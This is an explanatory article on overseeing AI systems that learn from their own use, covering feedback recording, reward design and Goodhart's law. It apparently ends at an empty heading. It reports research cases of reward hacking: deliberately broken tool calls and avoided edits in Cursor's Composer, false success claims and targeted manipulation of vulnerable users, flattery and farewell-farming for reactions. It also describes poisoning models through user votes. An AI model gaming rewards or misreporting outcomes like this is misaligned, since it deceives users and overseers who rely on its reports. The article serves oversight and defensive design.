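# Human oversight of AI systems that learn from their own use: feedback signals, reward design and gaming

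## How systems learn from their own use, and what people still decide

Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems change after release based on what happened while people used them. The company that runs such a system records its work, turns some of those records into scores, and uses the scores to produce the next version. Human oversight here means deciding what to record, what counts as a good result, how to check a new version, and whether to release it.

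Programmers of conventional software write the behaviour they want into the code, whereas AI developers shape behaviour less directly. *Participatory AI* (2025) lists training data, model architecture, prompts and human feedback among the means they use. Learning from use, which the code-editor company Cursor already practises, makes control even less direct, because much of the feedback is a by-product of ordinary work and was not written to teach the system.

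### The improvement loop

A hypothetical coding assistant receives 100,000 tasks a day. It completes 90% of the 70,000 easy tasks and 30% of the 30,000 hard ones. That comes to 63,000 plus 9,000 completed tasks, or 72% of the total.

The cycle starts when a programmer asks the assistant to fix a date error in a billing program. The assistant edits two files and runs the tests. The company stores the request, the edits, the test results and what the programmer did next, which was to keep one edit and undo the other. These records are *operational data*. The kept edit and the undone edit are also *feedback signals*, recorded events that the company takes as evidence of how well the assistant did. People can also give feedback more deliberately by choosing between two answers, ranking several or giving a rating. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes how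 developers convert such responses into structured preference data for training.

A *grader*, which may be a test, a program, another model or a person, then scores the attempt. From these scores and the feedback signals, the company computes a number, the *reward*, and updates the system, changing it so that the reward goes up. The company then checks the new version on *held-out* tasks, which it has kept away from training and from the assistant. This check is an *evaluation*, used to judge the system rather than to train it. If whoever is responsible is satisfied with the results, the company releases the new version, and the next day's records come from that version's work. The company saves each version of the model as a *checkpoint* so that it can restore an earlier one if the release goes badly (a *rollback*).

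In this *improvement loop*, each version affects the records used to improve the next, so mistakes can become harder to detect. If a new version handles hard tasks badly, programmers may stop giving it those tasks, and the next batch of records will then contain fewer of the failures that would have exposed the problem.

### What an update changes

An update can change the model's weights, the text and settings stored alongside the model, or the code and training recipe for a successor. How much a reviewer can see varies greatly among these three kinds of update.

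A model's *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that training sets and that govern its output. *Position: Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (Liu and van der Schaar, 2025) describes the know-how in them as implicit. Comparing the weights before and after an update shows a very large number of slightly different values. Researchers can recover some meaningful structure from weights, but they cannot reliably tell from these differences that, for example, the invented assistant has become more likely to delete a failing test. Reviewers therefore examine the records and rewards that went into the update, and compare what the old and new checkpoints produce on the same tasks.

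Stored text is much easier to read. Liu and van der Schaar give the example of Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each new skill as executable code in a library. Anyone can open the library and see what the agent added. Engineers call everything around the model its *harness*, including the standing instructions, memories, tool definitions and stopping rules. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, note that people can inspect and edit a harness from outside, and the agent can edit it too. Changes to the harness also accumulate indefinitely, while a corrected answer disappears when the session ends.

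Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, warn that a system which adds a rule after every failure ends up with instruction files full of contradictory rules. They describe a more disciplined loop that leaves the weights fixed. An optimising program looks for failures that recur across many runs, proposes a patch to the harness, validates it and deploys it. The formal aim is to find the harness with the highest expected pass rate while keeping the average running cost within a budget. A patch is accepted only if the altered code actually runs during testing and the new harness does no worse than the starting one on held-out tasks. They also keep the grading scripts and logs in read-only storage so that the optimiser cannot pass a test by rewriting it.

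Their method for diagnosing failures helps developers choose what to update. If the model identifies the right file and the right fix but the editing tool rejects the format of its patch, the harness is at fault. Changing the harness won't help when every tool works and every retry still fails on the logic. The invented assistant fails 21,000 hard tasks a day, and its developers would need to know how many of those failures come from the harness and how many from the model before changing either.

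A system can also help develop its successor by writing training code, preparing data or proposing changes to the training recipe. People can read the code and sample the data as they would a colleague's, but they can see how this work affects the new model only after training it, when the effects are already in its weights.

### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning is a standard way of using rewards to change a model's weights. In a common version, the model makes several attempts at the same task. Say the invented assistant tries eight times to fix a bug, without anyone showing it how, and two attempts pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Each passing attempt is 0.75 above the average, and each failing one is 0.25 below it. The training program adjusts the weights slightly, in proportion to those differences, so that the steps in the passing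 attempts become more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. Then it moves on to the next task.

A score doesn't show how an attempt passed the test. If one attempt repaired the fault and another wrote in the answer the test checks for, both score 1, and training makes both approaches more likely.

The choice of tasks also affects how much the system learns. When all eight attempts at a task get the same score, none is above or below the average, so the system learns nothing from that task. If each attempt at an easy task has an independent 90% chance of success, all eight will succeed about 43% of the time. If each attempt at a hard task has a 30% chance, all eight will fail only about 6% of the time. With these invented numbers, the hard tasks are more informative, provided the grader is reliable on them.

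### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Test results and whether a programmer keeps an edit are both *proxies*, measurable quantities that stand in for what people want. Code can pass the tests without working correctly, and a programmer may keep a bad edit because it looked fine.

A bus company that wants to give passengers good service might pay drivers a bonus for punctuality. At first, drivers leave the depot more promptly. Then some discover that the surest way to keep to the timetable is to drive past crowded stops, which improves the punctuality figures again but leaves passengers behind. Punctuality was decent evidence of good service until the company started paying for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy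 in 1975.

The drivers are *gaming* the bonus by raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It can happen without the model intending anything, because training reinforces whatever scored well. *Over-optimisation* occurs when training optimises a proxy so heavily that performance on the real goal stops improving or gets worse.

The invented assistant could get a higher reward while completing fewer tasks, without any intent to cheat. Suppose it may decline tasks, and its reward is the share of accepted tasks that it completes. If it declined every hard task, its completion rate would rise from 72% to 90%, but it would complete 63,000 tasks a day instead of 72,000.

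Chen and colleagues treat this dependence on the score as the field's common bottleneck. They argue that every improvement loop rests on the claim that some signal can replace human judgement. They find that self-training works where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and code, and degrades where no program can. This is a pattern across a young literature rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but it fits the arithmetic above, in which the loop improves what the signal measures.

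### How responsibility moves

Developers still give their systems instructions, write specifications of how a model should behave, and train on demonstrations, which are examples of the work done well. But the reward also shapes behavior, and it can conflict with a written rule. The developers of the invented assistant might forbid it to alter tests, while their reward gives credit for every altered test that turns a failure into a pass. Training on thousands of scored attempts a day could then weaken the assistant's adherence to the rule.

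According to Liu and van der Schaar, people still set the pool of tasks, the method of learning and the measure of success in most self-improving systems. In STaR, a 2022 method for training a model on its own successful reasoning, people supplied the questions and correct answers and controlled the order of the tasks. Voyager chose its own next tasks, but people had fixed its learning procedure. Liu and van der Schaar see these fixed parts as a limitation, because they stop working when the tasks change or the agent outgrows them, and want agents to take over more of the job. However, the fixed parts are useful for oversight because people can still intervene there. Liu and van der Schaar also call for oversight that develops along with the agents.

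Systems also differ in how much people check. Chen and colleagues distinguish three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal drives improvement while people audit the results and control release. In the third, a fully closed loop, nobody reviews the changes. Nearly all the work they surveyed uses the second arrangement.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the shift at the company, which develops the Claude models. Engineers there can give Claude a loosely specified problem and no longer need to supply the method, only the goal. In one recurring test, Claude must speed up code that trains a small model while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. In another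 project, agents working on an open problem in AI safety recovered 97% of a performance gap, compared with the 23% that two human researchers had recovered in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. In both cases people supplied a goal and a way of scoring it, which is where Goodhart's law applies.

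According to the essay, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Favaro and Clark conclude that the human role is "narrowing at each step". Engineers are moving from writing code to reviewing it, and review has become a bottleneck. Choosing problems and deciding which results to trust remain human strengths for now, though Claude is also improving on Anthropic's tests of research judgement. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

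These figures are self-reported and concern a product that Anthropic sells. The company itself calls lines of code an imperfect measure. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* cites a later, higher figure from a stock-market filing, in which Anthropic attributes more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026 to Claude. The figures do not establish a ten-point rise. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the company does not define a contribution and concedes that no third party has verified several of its metrics. The June essay already mentions estimates of 90% or more that include scripts and experimental code.

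METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that development is running at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and its finding that researchers use the models mainly as assistants. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had redacted a lot, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). There is therefore some independent evidence that development is speeding up, but outsiders cannot check most of the detail.

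The work of supervising AI is growing. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports an Anthropic study in which setting up, directing and supervising AI rose from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

### The duties

By default, a system's feedback loop should not have the authority to change the system's goals. According to *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026), a proposed repair needs a check before use, but a change in recorded preferences does not by itself authorise a change in the deployed goal. If the records showed that programmers accept more edits when the invented assistant skips its tests, someone with the authority would still have to decide whether it should skip them.

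| Duty | The decision | If people neglect it |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Which events to store, and what each is evidence of | Failures that leave no trace count as successes |
| Reward | Which signals raise the score, and by how much | Training favours whatever is easiest to score |
| Grade | Who or what scores an attempt, and who may alter the grader | Wrong work passes, and training makes it more common |
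| Evaluate | Which held-out measurements judge a new version | The reward rises and nobody knows whether the work improved |
| Detect | What a *monitor* (a program or model that flags suspicious cases) reads, and who follows up | Gaming carries over into later versions |
| Correct | Whether to repair the reward, the grader, the model or all of them | The same exploit returns after the next update |
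| Approve | Who may release an update, on what evidence, and what triggers a rollback | A faulty version reaches every user before anyone can stop it |

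## Recording feedback from use

When a programmer keeps an edit, the record does not show why. The edit may have been right, but perhaps nobody has run the program yet, or a tired programmer accepted the edit without reading it. Someone has to choose how to interpret kept edits, and training then applies that interpretation to every task.

### Setting up the record

AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends recording feedback on single actions, whole tasks and whole sessions. An action might be a *tool call*, a request by the model to read a file or run a command, which either works or fails. A task succeeds if the agent did the job correctly, and a session succeeds if the user got what they wanted. Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. In the billing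 example, every tool call might work and every test might pass, but the programmer might still give up because the invoices carry the wrong date.

The company then writes down what counts as success and failure, preferably before anyone looks at the results. The programmer in the billing example kept one edit and undid the other. A company that scores edits would record one success and one failure, while one that scores tasks might record a single failure. Either rule can work, but results from different versions can't be compared if the rule changes between them.

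The company also has to choose how long to wait before it treats an outcome as settled. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the developers of an open-source training system imitated Cursor's method. Their software records a rejection if the programmer makes some other edit or does not accept a suggestion within ten seconds. Ten seconds suits a suggestion of a few words but would be far too short for a bug fix. Suppose programmers discover half of the invented assistant's 28,000 daily failures within an hour and the other half over the following week. A company that counts everything not undone within an hour as a success would record 86,000 successes instead of 72,000. Waiting a week would correct the figure, but by then the company may have replaced the version that did the work. One compromise is to train on the one-hour results and use the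 one-week results to measure how often the earlier ones were wrong.

To link an outcome to the action that caused it, each record needs a task number, the checkpoint and harness version that did the work, the exact edit, and the times of the edit and the outcome. Without the version label, a complaint on Tuesday about Monday's edit would count against Tuesday's version. Outcomes can also be linked to the wrong action within one conversation. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of repeatedly improving chat models in live use, reports that models trained to predict users' reactions relied too heavily on the mood of earlier messages and too little on the quality of the latest reply.

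Many tasks end without a recorded outcome, because the programmer closes the laptop or never gives a rating. The company can leave these cases out, count them as failures or keep them in a separate category. Leaving them out is safe only if they would have succeeded about as often as the rest. Suppose the invented assistant's users rate one success in fifty and one failure in ten. The company would receive 1,440 positive ratings and 2,800 negative ones. Ratings alone would put the success rate at 34%, when the true rate is 72%.

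Finally, the company has to keep the logs where the assistant cannot alter them. *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* (2026), a programmer's examination of the files on one computer, found a database of AI-written code and another of chat history. An assistant that can run commands on a user's computer might be able to change such files. It is safer to copy each event to a server where the assistant's account cannot edit or delete anything. Shah and Kathrotia's read-only logs serve the same purpose. The server should also count incoming requests separately, so that staff notice when some have no matching record. AWS recommends alarms on collection rates, because a recording system can stop working unnoticed.

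### Comparing the signals

Ratings are easy to interpret but very scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1% of its messages. The Meta team chose hearts because they were plentiful enough in total, clearly positive, and associated with people coming back. A share of hearts ten percentage points higher on a user's first day was correlated with 8% higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. However, hearts were poor evidence of accuracy. The team trained a model to predict them, treating every message without a heart as a negative example. The model was bad at telling true answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals.

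*CharacterFlywheel* reports further problems with ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predicted ratings favoured long answers over questions. Users also rated at the end of a conversation, when people exchange pleasantries, which rewarded flattery of the kind that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differed between romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict ratings well from the type of request alone, regardless of the reply's quality. *CharacterFlywheel* used the predictions as an extra score for ranking candidate answers but did not train directly against them.

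| Signal | Delay | Noise | Coverage | How a system could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Seconds to minutes | High: mood and type of request affect it | Very low | Flatter the user or agree with them |
| Kept edit | Minutes to days, depending on the waiting time | Moderate: people keep bad code and delete good code when plans change | High wherever the system edits code | Make only small, safe edits |
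| Follow-up message | Minutes to hours | High: someone must interpret the tone, and silence is ambiguous | Partial: many users never reply | Claim success or end the conversation |
| Completed outcome, such as a repair that still works a week later | Hours to weeks | Lower, though other people's work also affects it | Partial: the company must be able to trace the result | Alter the tests or avoid hard tasks |

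Kept edits would be the best everyday signal for the invented assistant because they cover most of its work. Completed outcomes arrive too slowly to drive frequent updates, but the company could follow up on a random sample of kept edits to find out how many worked.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

The first model Cursor trained on live feedback was Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) gives a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a suggestion's chance of acceptance is *p*, the average score for showing it is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

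The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes on the same traffic, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions.

By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, its model for longer coding jobs. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes one cycle. Software in the editor records how the programmer responds to the model's work. Cursor's servers collect billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, and turn the responses into rewards. A training program then adjusts all the model's weights. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, whose tasks come from its own engineers' coding sessions, and releases it if there is no significant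 regression. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in one day.

The speed is meant to keep the data current. To estimate how a small change in the model's behaviour would affect its reward, the learning method needs examples of what the current model does. After an update, the older records show the behaviour of a different model. Jackson and colleagues say that training on them would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Even current data are noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

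Cursor also trains Composer on simulated tasks, but finds the programmer harder to simulate than the computer. Models may also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one. Training on real use avoids both problems but weakens oversight somewhat. Composer's users usually respond within an hour, soon enough for a five-hour cycle, but a fault that appears a week later cannot affect the decision to release.

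Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. Edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait for a response, fell by 10.3%. These are Cursor's own figures, published without sample sizes or margins of error. The first two measure user reactions and are close to what the loop rewards, so they are weaker evidence of better code than an independent check of the edits would be.

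### Broken tool calls and missing failures

Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. That might seem like harmless cleaning of the data. But Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. (It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.)

The hypothetical assistant would distort the figures by breaking its tool calls, just as it would by declining hard tasks. Suppose it starts breaking its calls on all 30,000 hard tasks and handles the easy ones as before.

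| Behaviour and recording rule | Tasks counted | Tasks completed | Reported success | True success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 100,000 | 72,000 | 72% | 72% |
| Breaks its calls on hard tasks, and the company discards them | 70,000 | 63,000 | 90% | 63% |
| Breaks its calls on hard tasks, and the company counts them as failures | 100,000 | 63,000 | 63% | 63% |

The reward explains why training would move the assistant in this direction. Suppose the company scores kept work +1 and failed work −1. If attempts at a hard task succeed 30% of the time, they score 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A discarded attempt has no effect on training, which amounts to a score of 0. Since 0 is better than −0.4, each update makes broken calls on hard tasks slightly more likely. Attempts at easy tasks average +0.8, so the assistant keeps attempting those.

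This push depends on the training program using the same baseline for all tasks, here zero. If the baseline were the average score on all tasks, +0.44, the push would be stronger, because a typical attempt at a hard task would fall 0.84 below it. The push disappears if the program compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same task. The baseline for a hard task would then be −0.4, and an average attempt would be neither rewarded nor penalised. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of comparison in simulated training, where the model tries each problem several times. Real requests usually get one response, so RLinf's developers had to give up this comparison.

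Cursor repaired the fault by including broken calls as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would score −1, so even a hard attempt worth −0.4 would be the better choice. The repair also works when the program compares attempts at the same task. It can penalize the model unfairly if a server outage caused the failure, so the company should record the cause of each broken call using information the model does not control.

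By counting the missing results, staff could notice the problem before they understood it. If 63,000 tasks succeeded, 7,000 failed and 30,000 have no result, the true success rate could be anywhere from 63% to 93%. A report that gives only the 90% success rate among tasks with a recorded result omits that range. Sorting the missing cases by type of task would show that all of them were hard.

### How a system changes its own data

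Data can also change because people react to the system. Suppose a new version of the hypothetical assistant completes 20% of hard tasks, down from 30%, and programmers respond by giving it half as many hard tasks. It now completes 63,000 of 70,000 easy tasks and 3,000 of 15,000 hard ones. Its overall success rate rises from 72% to about 78%, although it has become worse at hard tasks and no better at easy ones. On the original mix of tasks, its rate would have fallen to 69%.

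Researchers call this *performative prediction*, meaning that a model's output changes the people or events that supply its later data. The effect can grow over repeated updates, as the assistant gets less training on hard tasks and the company concludes from the logs that nobody needs help with them. Retraining can settle on a version that looks best on the data it helped produce, even though users would do better with a different one.

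Tab has a milder form of the problem. When it withholds a suggestion, the programmer cannot accept or reject it, so the log does not show whether the programmer would have wanted it. A company can recover some of this information by showing a small random share of the suggestions the system would normally withhold. It could also compare versions of the invented assistant on a fixed mix of 70% easy and 30% hard tasks, whatever mix arrives that day.

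### Training on users' approval

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is more likely to be caught in real use than in simulation, because real users notice when their work isn't done. Each attempt then works like a bug report. The argument is reasonable for an assistant that stops editing code, but it assumes that users can see the failure and are willing to object.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, in repeated rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a user asked the model to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, the model was claiming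 that the booking had succeeded or suggesting that the trip was a bad idea.

In another setting, users talked to the model about harmful habits. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement of the habits. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them from clues about their character and encouraged their habits, while still giving the others appropriate advice. Damage to so few people is easy to miss in an average. If the invented assistant failed every task for 2% of its users and served the rest as before, its overall success rate would fall only from 72% to about 70.6%.

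The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly helped. They used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the false claims of success, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Those tests often missed the problem even without the added examples. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored about the same as the original on tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

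These results show that training on flawed feedback can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it. The experiments do not measure how often this happens in real products, because they had no real users and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. The effect also appeared in larger models, including Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (weights).

The later test at Meta did involve real users. Han and colleagues trained versions of a chatbot partly on predicted heart reactions and gave each version at least a million prompts. The version that weighted hearts most heavily received 28% more of them, but it scored 16% lower on a separate measure of helpfulness and said "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.72%. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, since users often left one as they ended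 a conversation, and the chatbot began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts and scored 4% lower on helpfulness, without the repeated farewells. These effects are much milder than those Williams and colleagues saw, though the Meta team did not test whether the chatbot treated vulnerable users differently.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) simulated 20,000 conversations with a mixture of ordinary and biased users and trained models on them. Biased users making up 10% of the population were enough to make a model markedly less honest. The size of such effects varies between models. In a separate experiment, making 1% of the training examples bad medical advice reduced one honesty score by 25% in Qwen2.5-7B and by 8% in Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers have tried to reduce deception with rewards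 that specifically target it and with signals from self-monitoring, according to *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026).

### Poisoned feedback

Some users may give false feedback on purpose. In experiments on small models, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that an attacker with an ordinary account could do harm using only prompts and votes. The attacker led the model to produce a mixture of normal and harmful answers and then voted for the harmful ones. After hundreds of these interactions, the retrained model repeated invented facts, gave out false financial news or wrote insecure code in other contexts. Its general test scores hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack. These results challenge two assumptions that companies have often made, that one person's votes make little difference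 among thousands and that training on votes changes a model's tone more than its knowledge.

For comparison, the researchers placed poisoned examples directly in the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do. These examples made up a tenth of the data, and the model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice trials. That result is an upper bound on the damage. One attacker on a large service would supply a far smaller share of the votes, but the smaller share may not offer much protection, because Hillel and colleagues cite research in which the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

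Limiting how many votes count from each account would make manipulation harder. If the company behind the invented assistant counted at most ten votes per account in each update, an attacker who needed several hundred would have to control dozens of accounts. Staff could also examine any unusual answer that gets most of its approval from a few accounts, particularly new ones.

### Repairs to failures that never happened

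An automated repair program that reads logs may also identify failures that never occurred. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested models that read logs and propose changes to an agent's harness. The logs came from a simple board game, and each entry recorded whether a move was legal. The models could switch on several *guardrails*, pieces of code that correct or block certain actions. One guarded against a violation that could not occur in normal play.

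When the researchers inserted a real violation, the models switched on the right guardrail in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and the logs had no noticeable pattern, they never switched it on. But when a square happened to repeat across several legal games, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs and described a violation that had not happened. glm-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15 runs, and two of the five models never made the mistake.

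The error required a pattern that resembled a familiar game rule, a list of rules that might be incomplete, and an instruction that assumed there were failures to fix. Removing any one of these eliminated the error when a model made a single proposal. A company can therefore reduce the risk by telling the repair program that the logs may contain no failures and by stating which rules apply.

The risk returned when the models made repeated proposals and the system accepted any change that did not lower the score. Even with a neutral instruction, the needless guardrail had entered 11 of 60 runs by the fourth round. It did nothing in the game, so removing it would not have improved the score, and the system had no procedure for removing anything. Accepting only changes that raised the score reduced the problem, but in two runs the needless guardrail still got in because it was batched with useful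 repairs that raised the score.

Wang and colleagues eliminated needless guardrails by accepting a guardrail only if the proposal cited a failure in the logs and a separate program confirmed that the failure was real and that the guardrail stopped it. The two useful repairs were still adopted in all 60 runs. The experiment used one artificial game in which an exact check was possible. Programmers working on the invented assistant could apply the same rule by requiring each proposed repair to name a failed task and include a test that reproduces the failure.

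### Consent and privacy

Consent and privacy limit what a company may record. Requests to a coding assistant can contain passwords, customers' details and code that belongs to an employer. Information that a company stores for one purpose can also be useful for another. *Inside Cursor's Agent Traces* describes databases that contained no explicit record of accepted and rejected edits, but concludes that they held enough information to reconstruct meaningful signals of that kind.

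RLinf's developers suggest starting with users who have opted in to trying new models. This approach respects people's choices but creates another gap in the data. If banks and hospitals decline, the company will learn little about how well its assistant handles their code. The company also needs permission before training begins, because deleting a record later does not remove its effect on the model's weights.

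## Designing the reward

The log for one bug fix might show that a test passed, that the user kept the edit, and that the user sounded annoyed in a message. A training program needs a single number for the attempt, so someone has to decide how much each of these counts toward it.

### Combining the signals

Developers often put the signals on a common scale, multiply each by a weight and add the results. Suppose a programmer asks the invented assistant whether her design for a payment system is sound. A candid answer that points out a flaw scores 0.8 on quality and 0.5 on approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 on quality and 0.9 on approval. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval a weight of *w*, the reward is 0.8 + 0.5*w* for the candid answer and 0.6 + 0.9*w* for the flattering one.

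| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 | Candour |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.05 | Neither |
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Flattery |

The tipping point of 0.5 depends on the scale of each signal. If the company recorded approval out of 100, a weight of 0.01 would have the same effect as a weight of 1 does here. Some developers divide each signal by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.1 for quality and 0.2 for approval. The candid answer then leads by two units on quality, the flattering one leads by two units on approval, and the tipping point moves to 1. An engineer who changed the scaling but not the weights would therefore change how much the reward favors flattery, perhaps without noticing.

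In a weighted sum, a high score on one signal can make up for a low score on another. A hard limit prevents this. If the company gave no credit to any answer below 0.7 on quality, the flattering answer would lose whatever the weights were. Hard limits suit things that a company would never trade away, such as the safety of a customer's data. However, a hard limit is only as reliable as the measurement behind it. And if every attempt at a task breaks the limit, they all score zero and the system learns nothing from that task.

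Developers also commonly subtract a penalty when the new model moves far from an earlier one, the *reference model*. They measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. To calculate it, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier each of the new model's answers is under the new model than under the reference model, then average the results. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical. The penalty helps because most of the evidence behind the reward concerns answers like the reference model's, so a high score for a very different answer is less reliable.

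The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits a bad incentive but does not reverse it. Suppose the reference model flatters 10% of the time, and approval has a weight of 1, so flattery earns 0.2 more than candour. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of divergence, the model maximises its net reward by flattering 45% of the time. Doubling the penalty lowers this to 23%.

For a system that learns continually, the choice of reference model matters as much as the size of the penalty. If the company measured each update from the previous release, three fully trained updates would raise flattery from 10% to 45%, then 86%, then 98%. If it measured every update from the original model, flattery would rise to 45% and stay there.

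### Who makes the value judgements

A weight of 0.5 on approval means the company will give up half a point of quality for one point of approval. Engineers may set this number, but they cannot determine by measurement what it should be. Meta's test of heart reactions showed how much helpfulness fell as hearts increased, but someone still had to decide whether the extra hearts were worth the loss. If engineers instead adjust the weights until an evaluation improves, whoever chose the evaluation has made that judgement.

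Using one set of weights for everyone also means choosing between users' conflicting preferences. A hobbyist may want fast, confident edits, while a programmer at a hospital may prefer a slower assistant that asks before changing anything. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which blamed that model's flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback, acknowledges that one default cannot suit every preference among 500 million weekly users. The company said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight and let users choose among several personalities. Personal settings let users make some of these choices themselves, though the company still decides which settings to offer.

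It helps to discuss examples before numbers. The person responsible for the invented assistant could rank the answers in each of fifty pairs, including the candid and flattering ones above, and engineers could then check whether the proposed reward ranks them the same way. If it doesn't, either the weight or the ranking needs another look. The company should keep these pairs, the reasons for the weights and the name of the person who approved them, so that a later change of scale does not undo the decision unnoticed.

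### Scoring a step or the finished task

Cursor found that the point at which it scored its model, Composer, could strongly affect the model's behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues explain that, because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed. Without intervention, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply, but staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise it.

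Cursor has not published the exact reward or the fix, but a simplified example shows how this could happen. Suppose a successful edit scores +1, a failed edit −1 and a question 0. On a task with a 40% chance of success, editing scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher even if the answer would not help. The model therefore asks whenever its chance of success is below 50%, and it can ask again after the programmer replies.

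Now suppose the company scores the finished task and subtracts 0.2 for the interruption. If the model's question yields no information, the model still gets −0.2 from the edit and loses another 0.2, for a total of −0.4.

| Scoring rule and task | Edit at once | Ask first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each step; a question would not help (40% success) | −0.2 | 0 | Ask |
| Score the finished task; a question would not help (40% success) | −0.2 | −0.4 | Edit |
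| Score the finished task; a question raises success from 30% to 80% | −0.4 | 0.4 | Ask |

In general, a question is now worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than half the penalty for asking, which here means more than ten percentage points. The size of the penalty is another value judgement. With a penalty of 1.2, the model would not ask even the very useful question in the last row, because asking would be worth −0.6 and guessing −0.4.

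The fix also depends on how the company records abandoned tasks. Some programmers will see a question from the system, give up and do the job themselves. If the company drops those tasks or scores them 0, the system can again avoid a bad score by asking. The company has to count an abandoned task as an outcome, usually a bad one.

Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on finished tasks to become more common as agents work for hours without supervision. Users will respond less often, but their judgment of a complete result will give a clearer signal than a reaction to one edit. The drawback is that one score must cover hundreds of steps. If a four-hour job fails, the score does not show when the mistake happened.

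### Guidance along the way

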